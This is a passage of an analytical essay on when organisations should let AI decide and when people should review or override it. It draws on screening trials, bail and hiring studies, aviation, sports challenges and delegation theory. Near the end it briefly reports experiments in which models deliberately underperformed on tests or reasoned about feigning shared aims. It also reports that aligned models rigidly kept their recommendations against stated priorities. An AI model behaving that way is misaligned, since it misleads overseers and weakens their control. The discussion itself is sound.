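PRAIM covered more radiologists and more makes of equipment than earlier trials, but it did not assign examinations at random. Some radiologists used the AI software for examinations it had tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the others. Eisemann and colleagues, some from the company that makes the system, changed their planned analysis to correct for this. More than half of the extra cancers were in situ, so some of the gain may be overdiagnosis. The researchers did not yet have results for interval cancers.

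Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Radiologists would have read 56.7 per cent fewer examinations, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI. In the AI group, radiologists had recalled 1,905 women despite a normal tag, and 20 of them had cancer. Leaving the normal-tagged examinations unread would have spared almost 1,900 women a false alarm and missed those 20 cancers, about one for every 7,700 examinations tagged as normal.

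But a careful radiologist might have found more than 20 cancers. In the group where neither radiologist used the software, they found 25 among 107,164 examinations that the AI classed as normal, almost twice the rate in the group that used it. The numbers are small, and the radiologists' choice of whether to use the software may explain the difference. Or they may have looked less carefully when they saw a normal tag. With the software, they spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those without a prediction.

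OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* summarises a trial of whether AI could exclude low-risk examinations from human reading. Among 31,301 women, the AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6 per cent and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 examinations. This result supports the calculation from PRAIM. MASAI and PRAIM both show that AI improved on standard screening, but neither tested an AI that decided every examination, so they do not show whether radiologists improved on the AI's decisions.

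### When the AI is confident and wrong

Under selective automation, nobody checks a case that the AI gets wrong with high confidence. Suppose a recession reduces the software's accuracy on the bank's 700 easy applications from 99 to 80 per cent, but the software still reports 99 per cent confidence. Dividing the cases would then lead to 185 mistakes, even if officers remained 85 per cent accurate on the hard applications. If officers decided all 1,000 applications at that accuracy, they would make 150 mistakes.

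Agarwal and colleagues note that an organisation can recalibrate the scores if conditions change slowly. To do this, it needs recent cases with known outcomes. A fact-checking service can get them quickly, but a bank may not have them until the recession is over.

A software update can also change which cases people see. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a screening AI on past mammograms. The older version gave its top score to 87.1 per cent of screen-detected cancers, and the newer version to 93.5 per cent. The MASAI trial used the older version. A clinic that applied the trial's rule to the newer version would therefore send a somewhat different set of examinations to two radiologists.

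Each version gave the top score to fewer than half of the interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read most of those examinations. Lowering the threshold would send more of them to a second radiologist, but it would save less work.

Calibration describes averages, so it does not solve this problem. A fraudster with flawless accounts may look like one of the bank's best customers. The software can be right about 99 per cent of the applications where it reports 99 per cent confidence and still miss every case of this new kind of fraud. The bank can reduce the danger by always sending certain applications to people, such as those for very large loans or for a new kind of business, however confident the software is.

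The bank can also check a random sample of the applications the software decides. An ordinary review by an officer would not be enough, because in 100 easy applications the software would make about 1 mistake and the officer about 15, so most of their disagreements would be the officer's mistakes. The bank would need a more thorough review, perhaps by two officers who phone the applicant's employer, and should compare the review's conclusions with repayments as they come in.

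### When staff see only the hard cases

When an AI decides only some cases, the people who decide the rest may lose practice on ordinary ones, and the cases they receive are no longer typical. A bank therefore cannot assume that its officers will judge hard applications as accurately as they did when easy ones were mixed in.

People may judge cases more accurately if they know how the cases left to them differ from the full set. Agarwal and colleagues consider an arrangement in which the AI classifies every statement with a score above 58 per cent as true and leaves the rest to people, who do not see the scores. When people judged all the statements without seeing the scores, they were right about 61.2 per cent of those with scores of 58 per cent or less. These statements are less likely to be true than the full set, and people who know this can be more sceptical, which the researchers predict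 would raise their accuracy to 65.3 per cent. A bank should likewise tell its officers how common defaults are among the applications it sends them.

People's accuracy also varies during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 82.7 per cent in the early morning to 71.7 per cent in the late morning. They designed a system that uses a person's recent accuracy to decide whether to send her the next case. It outperformed standard learning to defer, but they tested it on simulated experts. The system also needs feedback on whether the person's recent decisions were right, which a bank could not get in time to notice that an officer was tired.

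Hard cases usually take longer. In PRAIM, radiologists using the software spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the rest. If these times are typical, automating the 56.7 per cent of examinations tagged as normal would save only about 43 per cent of reading time. A bank that cut its staff in proportion to the number of applications it automated would leave the remaining officers too little time for the hard ones. Their accuracy might then fall below the software's 75 per cent, in which case the bank would have been better off letting the software decide those applications too.

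## When a person should be able to override

A bank that divides applications between software and officers has to do so before anyone has looked at them closely. An officer may later learn something about one of the software's cases that makes its decision plainly wrong. If she can override the software, replacing its decision with a different one, she can act on what she knows, but she can also act on a mistaken belief. Premise 4 therefore depends partly on whether an organisation can allow useful overrides without allowing too many harmful ones.

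### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book found that experts rarely predicted better than formulas, also gave the standard argument for sometimes overriding a formula. He imagined one that uses facts such as a professor's age and field to predict whether he will go to the cinema, and gives a 90 per cent chance that he will go tonight. If the professor then breaks his leg, anyone sensible would abandon the prediction. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data, but a person who has never seen a similar case can still work out that the professor will probably stay at home.

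A bank's software might approve a loan based on last year's accounts, and an officer might then hear that the applicant's only factory burned down last night. She should stop the loan. A language model given the same news would probably reach the same conclusion, so her only advantage is that she knows about the fire, and that advantage ends when somebody enters the news into the system.

The broken leg is a persuasive example because the fact is missing from the formula, easy to check and almost decisive. An officer's feeling that an applicant seemed evasive is also missing from the software's data, but it is neither easy to check nor almost decisive. In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that clinicians who were free to overrule a formula found too many exceptions.

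Even a well-informed officer may not want what the bank wants. In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, Xu (2024) models a manager who can either act on an algorithm's prediction or leave the decision to an employee with private information. Leaving it to the employee helps only if the manager, after seeing that information, would make the same choice as the employee.

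Suppose the bank wants to approve loans with a risk of default below 14 per cent, but an officer who fears blame approves only those below 8 per cent. The software puts an applicant's risk at 12 per cent. If the officer's own information will change this estimate to either 5 or 20 per cent, she and the bank will agree in both cases, so the bank should let her decide. If it will change the estimate to either 10 or 20 per cent, she will refuse the loan in both cases, although the bank would want to approve it at 10. The bank would then do better to approve it without asking her. Xu therefore concludes that requiring a human in the loop can make some decisions worse than having no human at all.

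### The arithmetic of override

Suppose the software makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. A reviewer with the power to override checks them all. She catches 60 per cent of the errors and wrongly reverses 2 per cent of the 9,900 correct decisions. She therefore fixes 60 errors but adds 198, which raises the total from 100 to 238.

If the software gets 10 per cent of 10,000 decisions wrong, the same reviewer fixes 600 of the 1,000 errors and wrongly overrides 180 of the 9,000 correct decisions. Her review therefore reduces the number of errors from 1,000 to 580.

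In general, let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and r the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly reverses. She reduces the number of errors when

c × e > r × (1 − e)

which is the same as

e > r/(r + c)

For this reviewer the break-even point is 0.02/0.62, or about 3.2 per cent. The table shows what happens to 10,000 decisions as the software improves and she stays the same.

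| AI's error rate | Errors without her | Errors with her | Share of her reversals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 580 | 77% |
| 5% | 500 | 390 | 61% |
| 3.2% | 320 | 322 | 50% |
| 1% | 100 | 238 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 204 | 3% |

As the software improves, the reviewer has far fewer errors to fix and slightly more correct decisions that she might wrongly overturn. A bank could hire her when she nearly halves the software's errors, update the software several times, and not notice that she now adds more errors than she fixes. She may also catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, because the obvious ones are likely to disappear first. If she caught only 30 per cent, the break-even error rate for the software would rise to 6.3 per cent.

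The last column suggests that, when all errors cost the same, a reviewer helps if more than half of her reversals are right. To check this, the bank needs to investigate only her reversals, because the decisions she leaves alone would have been the same without her. At an error rate of 1 per cent, that means investigating 258 of the 10,000 decisions.

The share of her reversals that must be right depends on how much harm the errors do. If each error she fixes would have done ten times as much harm as each one she introduces, only one reversal in eleven has to be right, so she would be worth having even at an error rate of 1 per cent.

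The bank could also let the reviewer override the software only when she can name and verify a fact that it did not have. She might then catch only 20 per cent of the software's errors but wrongly reverse only one in 1,000 of its correct decisions. If the software is wrong 1 per cent of the time, about 90 errors would remain in every 10,000 decisions, compared with 100 for the software alone. The numbers are invented, but they show why a rule that blocks most overrides can be better than one that trusts the reviewer's judgement.

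### Managers who overruled a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or answering calls. An algorithm used an online questionnaire to rate each applicant green (the best), yellow or red. The firms encouraged hiring managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

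The median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training, so the firms cared a lot about how long people stayed. Workers hired after the firms introduced the test stayed substantially longer than those hired without it. Among workers who had already left, those rated green on the test had stayed 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds.

Hoffman and colleagues then looked at 445 managers, who made about 91,000 hires using the test. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, even after the researchers accounted for applicants' ratings. If managers had made exceptions only when they had information the test missed, those who made more of them should have hired better workers.

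The researchers had figures on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and found no sign that exceptions raised it. They therefore had no evidence that these managers were choosing people who would work harder but leave earlier.

The firms did not assign discretion at random, and the data do not include job offers. If all of a manager's green applicants turned her down and she then hired yellow ones, she would appear to have made exceptions. The researchers tried to limit this problem but could not observe it directly. The result also concerns each manager's average, so some individual exceptions may have been good decisions.

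### Judges who departed from bail recommendations

The bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm with judges who decided without it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. The algorithm was the version of a risk assessment that a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States used from 2016 to early 2020. The judges overrode about 12 per cent of recommendations to release a defendant and more than half of those to detain one.

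A judge might override the algorithm because she is stricter than its designers, which isn't a mistake in prediction. To separate strictness from prediction errors, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked how many of the 80 that the algorithm rated safest would have missed a court date or been arrested again. For any of those 80 who had been jailed, they estimated the outcome from defendants whom other judges had released, since this city too assigned cases more or less at random.

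On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were similar for missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes counted separately, which makes it less likely that the judges were successfully pursuing a narrower aim.

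The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They were no more experienced than their colleagues and had similar politics, but far fewer had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did, and the defendants in those cases looked similar in the data the algorithm used. Their advantage seems to have come from how they used information outside that data.

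Angelova and colleagues checked this by training a new algorithm to imitate each group's decisions, using only the facts available to the original algorithm. Dawes had found that such imitations beat the experts they copied because they removed the noise. The weaker judges did worse than their imitation, as Dawes's finding would predict, but the better judges beat theirs, which suggests that they were adding something useful.

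The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state. They also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to jail other defendants who looked low-risk, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates. In a survey, they placed more importance than the better judges did on demographic factors such as race, and less on mental health, drug use and financial resources.

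These judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The useful facts were often in the report but not among the algorithm's inputs. A city could therefore try adding some of them to the algorithm, as well as teaching other judges to use them.

Judges' willingness to override also depends on the consequences they may face for a decision. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before they faced re-election, but misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases. This could be because judges find it safer to release someone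 when they can point to a recommendation.

An organisation that wants to let only its best people override the software must first identify them. To tell a loan officer whose overrides are right 60 per cent of the time from one whose overrides are right half the time, a bank would need to know the outcomes of about 150 overrides by each. It could learn these outcomes only from loans that an officer approved after the software had refused them.

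### When pilots must obey the machine

Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which exchanges signals with other aircraft. If two aircraft are within about half a minute of colliding, their systems coordinate, and one crew hears an order to climb while the other hears an order to descend. A controller on the ground might tell a crew to do the opposite.

This happened near Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002. A controller in Zurich noticed late that a Russian passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were at the same height on crossing paths. He was working alone at two screens, and maintenance had disabled part of his own warning system. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their TCAS ordered them to climb and the Boeing's ordered its crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew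 followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board died.

The controller did not know what orders the systems had given. German investigators found that the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so crews lacked a shared, clear instruction about which order to obey. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization told pilots to follow TCAS immediately, even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Controllers must not try to redirect a crew that has reported a TCAS order. Engineers also improved the software to better detect when one crew is not complying and reverse the orders.

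In this case, descending was not a bad choice in itself, since either aircraft could have descended safely if the other had climbed. The override was dangerous because another crew was relying on the machine's order, and neither the pilots nor the controller had time to discover that they disagreed. The exception for endangering the aircraft still allows an override in a broken-leg case, but only a very clear one.

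### Appealing to a machine in baseball

In baseball, when a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire calls a strike, which helps the pitcher, if the ball passed through the strike zone, and a ball, which helps the batter, if it didn't. South Korea's league gave all these calls to a machine in 2024. In 2026 Major League Baseball instead kept the umpire making every call but let the batter, catcher or pitcher immediately appeal to a camera system, whose ruling is final. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes Major League Baseball's choice to cost and technical limits, but also to a wish to preserve established umpiring and players' tactics.

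*Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, an Associated Press report published by KSL, records 10,557 challenges in the first regular season, or 4.35 per game. The machine overturned 5,686 of the calls, about 54 per cent. Catchers won 59 per cent of their challenges, batters 49 per cent and pitchers 40 per cent.

A failed challenge does not make a correct call wrong, as a bad override by a loan officer would. It costs the team the chance to correct a later call. Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026), in *Challenge or Pass?*, express the choice as a rule. A player should challenge when

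q × G > (1 − q) × L

where q is the probability that the machine will overturn the call, G is the number of runs the team can expect to gain if it does, and L is the expected cost of losing a challenge.

They describe two calls from the first inning. Overturning the first would have been worth 0.782 runs to the batter's team, and the second only 0.032. If losing a challenge would cost 0.1 runs, the first batter should challenge if he thinks he has at least an 11 per cent chance of being right, while the second needs at least a 76 per cent chance. The second batter challenged successfully, but the first let his call stand, although tracking data show that the umpire was wrong.

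A lost challenge does little harm near the end of a game, so players should take more risks then, and they did. KSL reports that the success rate fell from 61 per cent in the first three innings to 40 per cent in the ninth.

Pipping-Gamón and colleagues tested their rule on 983 games from the second half of the season. They estimate that teams following it would have challenged more often and succeeded at a lower rate, but gained 18.5 per cent more from corrected calls than they did from the players' actual choices. The estimate assumes that the rest of each game would have gone the same way, but it still shows why a manager should be careful about judging players by their success rate. The L.A. Times' *Dodgers, Angels receive surprising report cards* (2026) reports that the Dodgers' manager banned Andy Pages from challenging after he won 11 of 25 challenges in the regular season. The ban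 may have been sensible, but that also depends on how much those calls mattered.

A bank could similarly limit its officers' overrides so that they save them for cases where they know an important fact that the model doesn't take into account. However, an officer with overrides left at the end of the month might use them on weak cases, as baseball players do with leftover challenges in the ninth inning. The bank also can't check immediately whether she was right, as baseball can with its cameras.

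Appeals also miss many errors. Players challenged only about 3 per cent of eligible calls in the games Pipping-Gamón and colleagues used for their test, and Lee and colleagues found that players left many wrong calls unchallenged. Umpires' calls moved closer to the machine's strike zone in 2026, but the league also redefined the zone that year, which may explain part of the shift.

### How review changes the errors people make

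Tennis provides more evidence on how people respond when a machine can overrule them. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a line call and have it checked by Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared officials' original calls in 109 men's matches without these challenges and 589 with them. Hawk-Eye recorded the ball in every match, so the researchers could identify wrong calls even when nobody challenged them.

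Officials became more inclined to call close balls in. The rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points for balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, while the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls that landed equally close inside it.

Officials seem to have avoided wrong "out" calls, probably because the rules make them more awkward to correct. If an official wrongly calls a ball in during a rally and Hawk-Eye corrects this, the point is over. A wrong "out" call stops play, so after the correction the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may argue.

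Having Hawk-Eye to catch their mistakes did not make the umpires careless. Their overall error rate on balls within 100 millimetres of the line fell by 1.1 percentage points, a change that could be due to chance, but their error rate on the closest serves rose by 7.3 points. The table shows unadjusted errors per 100 calls within 100 millimetres of the line.

| | Mistaken "in" calls | Mistaken "out" calls |
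|---|---|---|
| Without challenges | 5.61 | 8.28 |
| With challenges, before correction | 6.19 | 6.27 |
| With challenges, after correction | 4.10 | 4.92 |

Tournaments did not adopt challenges at random. When Almog and colleagues looked only at events observed both with and without challenges, the shift towards "in" calls was smaller and could have been due to chance. But within matches, officials became less likely to repeat a mistake after the machine had reversed their call.

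Whether the shift is good depends on how harmful each error is. If both errors are equally harmful and correcting them has no drawbacks, the researchers calculate that officials' changed behaviour increases the system's value by about 32 per cent. If a mistaken "in" call is more than about four times as harmful as a mistaken "out" call, the change reduces the system's value. A bank that checks only the loans its officers approve should likewise expect them to refuse more good customers, because nobody will confront them with those errors.

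### Choosing who has the last word

When there are only seconds to act, a person can't investigate, and other people may already be relying on the machine. This favours the aviation rule if the machine is reliable. A bank that automatically blocks suspicious card payments has similarly little time, but it can release a payment an hour later, so it can let the software act at once and have a person hear complaints afterwards. A large transfer abroad is different, because the bank may not get the money back once the software has sent it. If there is time, a person with relevant facts should be able to stop the transfer before it is sent.

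Appeals work best when the people affected can recognise a mistake and want to correct it. In baseball, batters contest wrong strikes and catchers contest wrong balls, so somebody is looking for each kind of error. A customer whom the bank wrongly refuses a loan also has a reason to appeal, and she may know a decisive fact that the software has no record of, such as a new job. But nobody appeals against a loan that the bank should have refused, so the bank would have to look for those errors itself.

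A right to appeal to a machine requires a machine that can determine the correct answer. Cameras can do this for a tennis line call because the ball has already landed. Software that predicts loan defaults can only provide another forecast, so it makes less sense to let it overrule a loan officer who has verified that the borrower's factory burned down.

Where one kind of error is much more expensive than the other, the organisation can allow overrides in only one direction. A bank might let officers stop a loan that the software approved, but not approve one that it refused. If a default costs six times as much as the bank earns in interest on a good loan, stopping loans saves money when more than about one in seven of them would have defaulted. The bank could check this by making a small random share of the stopped loans anyway and seeing how many default, leaving out those where the officer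 has verified a clear problem, such as a fire.

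## Who really decides: authority and the structure of approval

A bank's officers can have the final say on every loan while its software determines almost every outcome. Economists call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models why people with formal authority often lack real authority. The model concerns managers and employees, but much of it also applies when the adviser is a machine.

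### Why managers approve what they have not checked

In the model, an employee looks for projects and proposes one to his manager, who can always reject it. Some possible projects would do serious harm, so neither of them would pick one blindly. The employee finds his favourite project with probability e. The manager can also investigate, and with probability E she finds her own favourite, which is worth B to her. If she finds it, she chooses it. If she doesn't, she approves the employee's proposal, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how well his choices suit her. Her expected payoff is

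E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of investigating

Suppose E is 0.2, e is 0.9 and α is 0.7. The employee's proposal goes ahead 72 per cent of the time, and in those cases he has real authority. The manager has good reason to rubber-stamp it, because she would get nothing if she rejected it without an alternative of her own.

She gains (1 − αe)B more from finding her own favourite than from relying on the employee, which is 0.37B here. With an adviser for whom e = 0.99 and α = 0.95, the difference falls to about 0.06B, so she has much less reason to investigate. Loan officers who barely check software that is nearly always right may therefore be using their time well. But this depends on knowing α, and an officer who overestimates it may check too little to discover her mistake.

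Aghion and Tirole show that managers also investigate less when they supervise many people or have to decide quickly. Software can put an officer in both positions by sending her 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) that organisations need to find out how many AI agents one expert can oversee without becoming too tired or making too many errors.

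### Who sets the options

An adviser can also gain control by choosing what the decision-maker sees. Suppose a small firm can't meet its loan repayments, and the bank's directors ask an AI how to respond. It suggests demanding the money, raising the interest rate or selling the debt, and the directors choose one of these. A six-month payment holiday might have been better, but nobody considers it because the AI didn't suggest it.

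Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that an AI system can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even when managers sign off on every decision. The company that buys the system may not fully control it either. Vendors train their models towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm, which is known as alignment. A buyer can write its own instructions for the model but usually can't undo this training.

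Park gave models business scenarios with two defensible options, then added legitimate reasons to prefer the option they had not favoured. The aligned version of Meta's Llama model was much less likely to change its recommendation than the version before alignment, and it ranked the interests of customers, staff and other groups differently. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic were at least as rigid, but Park could not test them before alignment, so the evidence that alignment caused this rigidity is weaker.

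Some rigidity is useful, since a bank should want a model that refuses to recommend deceiving customers whatever the commercial pressure. But rigidity is a problem if the directors decide to favour long-standing borrowers during a recession and the model keeps recommending something else. The directors could overrule the model, but only if they noticed that its recommendations didn't follow their decision.

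### When to let the better-informed party decide

A manager who knows less than her adviser could ask him for information and still decide herself. But if his aims differ from hers, he has a reason to distort what he reports. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, examined when she would do better to let him decide.

Suppose the right loan for a firm is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 million. An officer knows the right amount, but her bonus depends on how much she lends, so she wants to lend $100,000 more. If the bank lets her decide, every loan is $100,000 too large. If the bank instead asks her for the figure and sets the loan itself, she will exaggerate, and the bank will learn to discount what she says.

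In the standard model of such exchanges, the officer can credibly tell the bank only whether the right amount is above or below $300,000. The bank then lends $650,000 or $150,000. An officer whose client needs exactly $300,000 wants to lend $400,000, which is equally far from both amounts. She therefore prefers the larger loan when the client needs more than $300,000 and the smaller one when the client needs less, so she has no reason to misreport. The bank's typical (root-mean-square) error is about $176,000, so it would do better to let her decide and accept her $100,000 bias. In this example, delegation remains better until her bias reaches about $289,000, after which the bank should ignore her and lend everyone $500,000.

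Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the manager worse off unless the conflict of aims is extreme. This is awkward for organisations that rely on people to approve an AI's proposals. A veto can backfire partly because an employee who expects it will propose whatever he thinks will pass. Software won't do this just because a veto exists, but it may learn to if its developers train it on which proposals people approved.

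Organisations can also delegate a decision but restrict the options. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) tested this in a laboratory game with three projects, in which only the worker knew which was best. In theory, a manager should allow all three projects if the chance that her interests match the worker's is above 70 per cent. Between about 52 and 70 per cent, she should ban the project that could hurt her most, and below that she should impose her own choice. Participants who delegated imposed tighter limits when interests were less aligned, but many kept the decision and asked for advice instead. Asking for advice worked better than the simplest theory predicts, because workers mostly distorted the facts only when their interests conflicted with the manager's.

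A bank that refers all its largest loan applications to people, as suggested earlier, restricts its software in the same way. This limits the damage from each bad decision the software makes, although it could still make thousands of them.

### How authority changes people's effort

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to an organisation with an employee and an AI. The AI finds the organisation's best option with some probability, and the employee chooses how hard to search for her own favourite. If the AI has authority, her search matters only when the AI finds nothing, so she searches less. If she has authority, she searches harder, but not as hard as she would without an AI, because she can fall back on its suggestion.

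The table shows a simple version of the model. The employee's favourite option gives the organisation 90 per cent of its best possible payoff, and the AI's choice gives the employee half the benefit she would get from her favourite. Her search costs rise with the square of her chance of success.

| AI's chance of finding the best option | Her chance of success if she decides | Her chance of success if the AI decides | Organisation's payoff if she decides | Organisation's payoff if the AI decides |
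|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | – | 90 | – |
| 60% | 70% | 40% | 81 | 74 |
| 95% | 53% | 5% | 92 | 95 |

An AI that succeeds 60 per cent of the time makes the organisation worse off, no matter who decides, because the organisation loses more from the employee's reduced effort than it gains from the AI. With these numbers, giving an AI authority is better than having no AI only if the AI succeeds more than about 89 per cent of the time.

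Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sometimes want a less reliable AI than it could get, so that its staff keep working. It may even want one that tends to make choices its staff dislike, because they will then work harder to avoid relying on it.

These conclusions depend on how strongly people's effort responds, and in the example it responds very strongly. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, people worked less when the AI was certain, but the quality of their own evidence barely declined. There are also less wasteful remedies than buying worse software. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) quotes Athey as saying that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their jobs. For example, a bank might pay its officers a bonus for each serious error they find.

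### Where the comparison with an employee fails

Much of the theory of delegation concerns motivation. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an employee works harder when nobody can overrule him, and he may accept lower pay in return for control over decisions he cares about. An AI has no career or wage at stake, and it doesn't search less carefully because a manager rejected its last proposal. An organisation therefore doesn't need to give an AI authority to motivate it, so the case for delegating has to rest on the AI's accuracy, speed or cost.

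The bank also knows much less about an AI's aims than about a loan officer's. It can see why an officer paid by volume lends too much and estimate by how much. Dessein's argument for delegation assumes that the manager knows the adviser's bias. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof point out that if she is unsure of its direction or size, delegation may no longer be better than asking for advice.

Tomašev and colleagues say that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that an agent may still pursue a badly specified goal or exploit loopholes in how its developers measure success. They also cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on tests or reasoned about pretending to share their developers' aims. A good test result therefore does not prove that the system's α is high. The stakes are also higher than with one loan officer, whose odd preferences affect only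 her own loans, because the bank may use the same software in every branch.

An organisation could respond by increasing an AI's authority gradually. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes acting on a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and one from an independently checked source. The AI's weight changes with evidence about its reliability, which does not include its stated confidence. In simulations, this method did better than five simpler rules unless the AI was consistently poor. In that case, a rule that quickly fell back on the other source did better.

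Averaging works for deciding how many shares to buy, but a bank must either approve or reject a credit card application. It could instead raise the limit on what the software may approve. However, software with a good record on small loans may still judge large ones badly, especially if applicants for large loans try harder to deceive it.

### One approval or two

Many organisations require a second approval instead of choosing between the AI and a person. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies how an organisation's structure combines its members' mistakes. It compares hierarchies, in which a project needs everyone's approval, with polyarchies, in which one approval is enough.

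Imagine 100 good projects and 100 bad ones. An AI accepts 95 per cent of the good projects and 10 per cent of the bad, while a person accepts 80 per cent of the good and 30 per cent of the bad. If their errors are independent, the chance that both accept a project is 76 per cent for a good one (0.95 × 0.80) and 3 per cent for a bad one (0.10 × 0.30). In the last two columns of the table, each good project gains 1.

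| | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Total gain if a bad project costs 1 | Total gain if a bad project costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95 | 10 | 85 | 35 |
| Person alone | 80 | 30 | 50 | −100 |
| Both must approve | 76 | 3 | 73 | 58 |
| Either can approve | 99 | 37 | 62 | −123 |

The AI is better than the person at both parts of the job. Requiring both approvals also raises the number of mistakes from 15 to 27, because the organisation now rejects 24 good projects. But it accepts seven fewer bad ones. If a bad project costs L, the double check is better than the AI alone when

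7 × L > 19

so the break-even cost is about 2.7. As with the insurance adjusters described earlier, adding a person can increase the number of errors but reduce their total cost.

The bank in the first section earned $1,000 on a repaid loan and lost $6,000 on a default. On these 200 applications, it would make $58,000 if both the AI and an officer had to approve each loan, and $35,000 with the AI alone. If the AI goes first, officers need to read only the 105 applications it accepts, so the second check is worth having if it costs less than about $219 per application.

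The result also depends on the share of applications that are bad. If 90 per cent are good, the second approval pays only if a bad loan loses at least about 24 times what a good one earns. Below that ratio, the bank would do better to let the AI decide alone, even though the AI and the officer are as accurate as before.

Adding more people does not necessarily help either. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) also examines how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree. Suppose the AI sits on a committee with two officers who are each as accurate as the person in the table, and a project needs two votes out of three. If their errors are independent, the committee accepts 94.4 per cent of good projects and 13.2 per cent of bad ones. The AI alone does better on both, because the two weaker members can outvote it.

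A polyarchy, in which either party can approve a project, makes sense when rejecting a good project is much worse than accepting a bad one. In the example, it does better than the AI alone only when the loss from a bad project is less than about 0.15.

Xu describes a similar structure in child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. An algorithm scores reports of child maltreatment, and any report with a high enough score automatically goes forward for investigation. For the rest, a social worker sees the score and decides. The county has given the algorithm formal authority, but only to send reports forward. This arrangement makes sense when overlooking a child in danger is far worse than investigating an unfounded report, though unnecessary inquiries can also harm families.

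### When two checks are really one

The calculation for two approvals assumed that the person's errors were independent of the AI's. If she always copies the AI's answer, the two together accept 95 good projects and 10 bad ones, the same as the AI alone, so the organisation pays for a second check that changes nothing. If she copies half the time and judges the rest independently, they accept 85.5 good projects and 6.5 bad ones, which is halfway between the results of the AI alone and those of two independent checks.

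Two reviewers can also make the same mistakes without copying each other. The person in the example accepts 30 of the 100 bad projects, and if her errors are independent of the AI's, these include 3 of the 10 that the AI accepts. But suppose the projects are loans, and the AI accepted those 10 because the applicants submitted convincing false accounts. She might be fooled by 8 of them and accept only 22 of the other 90 bad loans. Her accuracy is unchanged, but requiring both approvals now lets through 8 bad loans instead of 3. The double check is then better than the AI alone only when a bad loan costs more than 9.5 times what a good one earns. At the bank's ratio of 6, total profit on the 200 applications would fall from $35,000 with the AI alone to $28,000 with the double check.

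Shared mistakes about good loans are less harmful. If the officer would refuse all 5 of the good loans that the AI refuses, the two together accept 80 good loans instead of 76.

To detect a shared blind spot, the bank has to find out how many of the AI's bad approvals the officer would stop. Measuring each reviewer's accuracy separately won't reveal it. The same test applies if the second reviewer is another AI, since AIs trained on similar data may have similar weaknesses.

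Adding a second approver can also make the first less careful. Aghion and Tirole show that when several managers share the benefit of an investigation, each has less reason to investigate, although having more managers can sometimes make up for this. If three departments must approve an AI's proposal, each may assume that the other two have read it.

### The dispute over nH Predict

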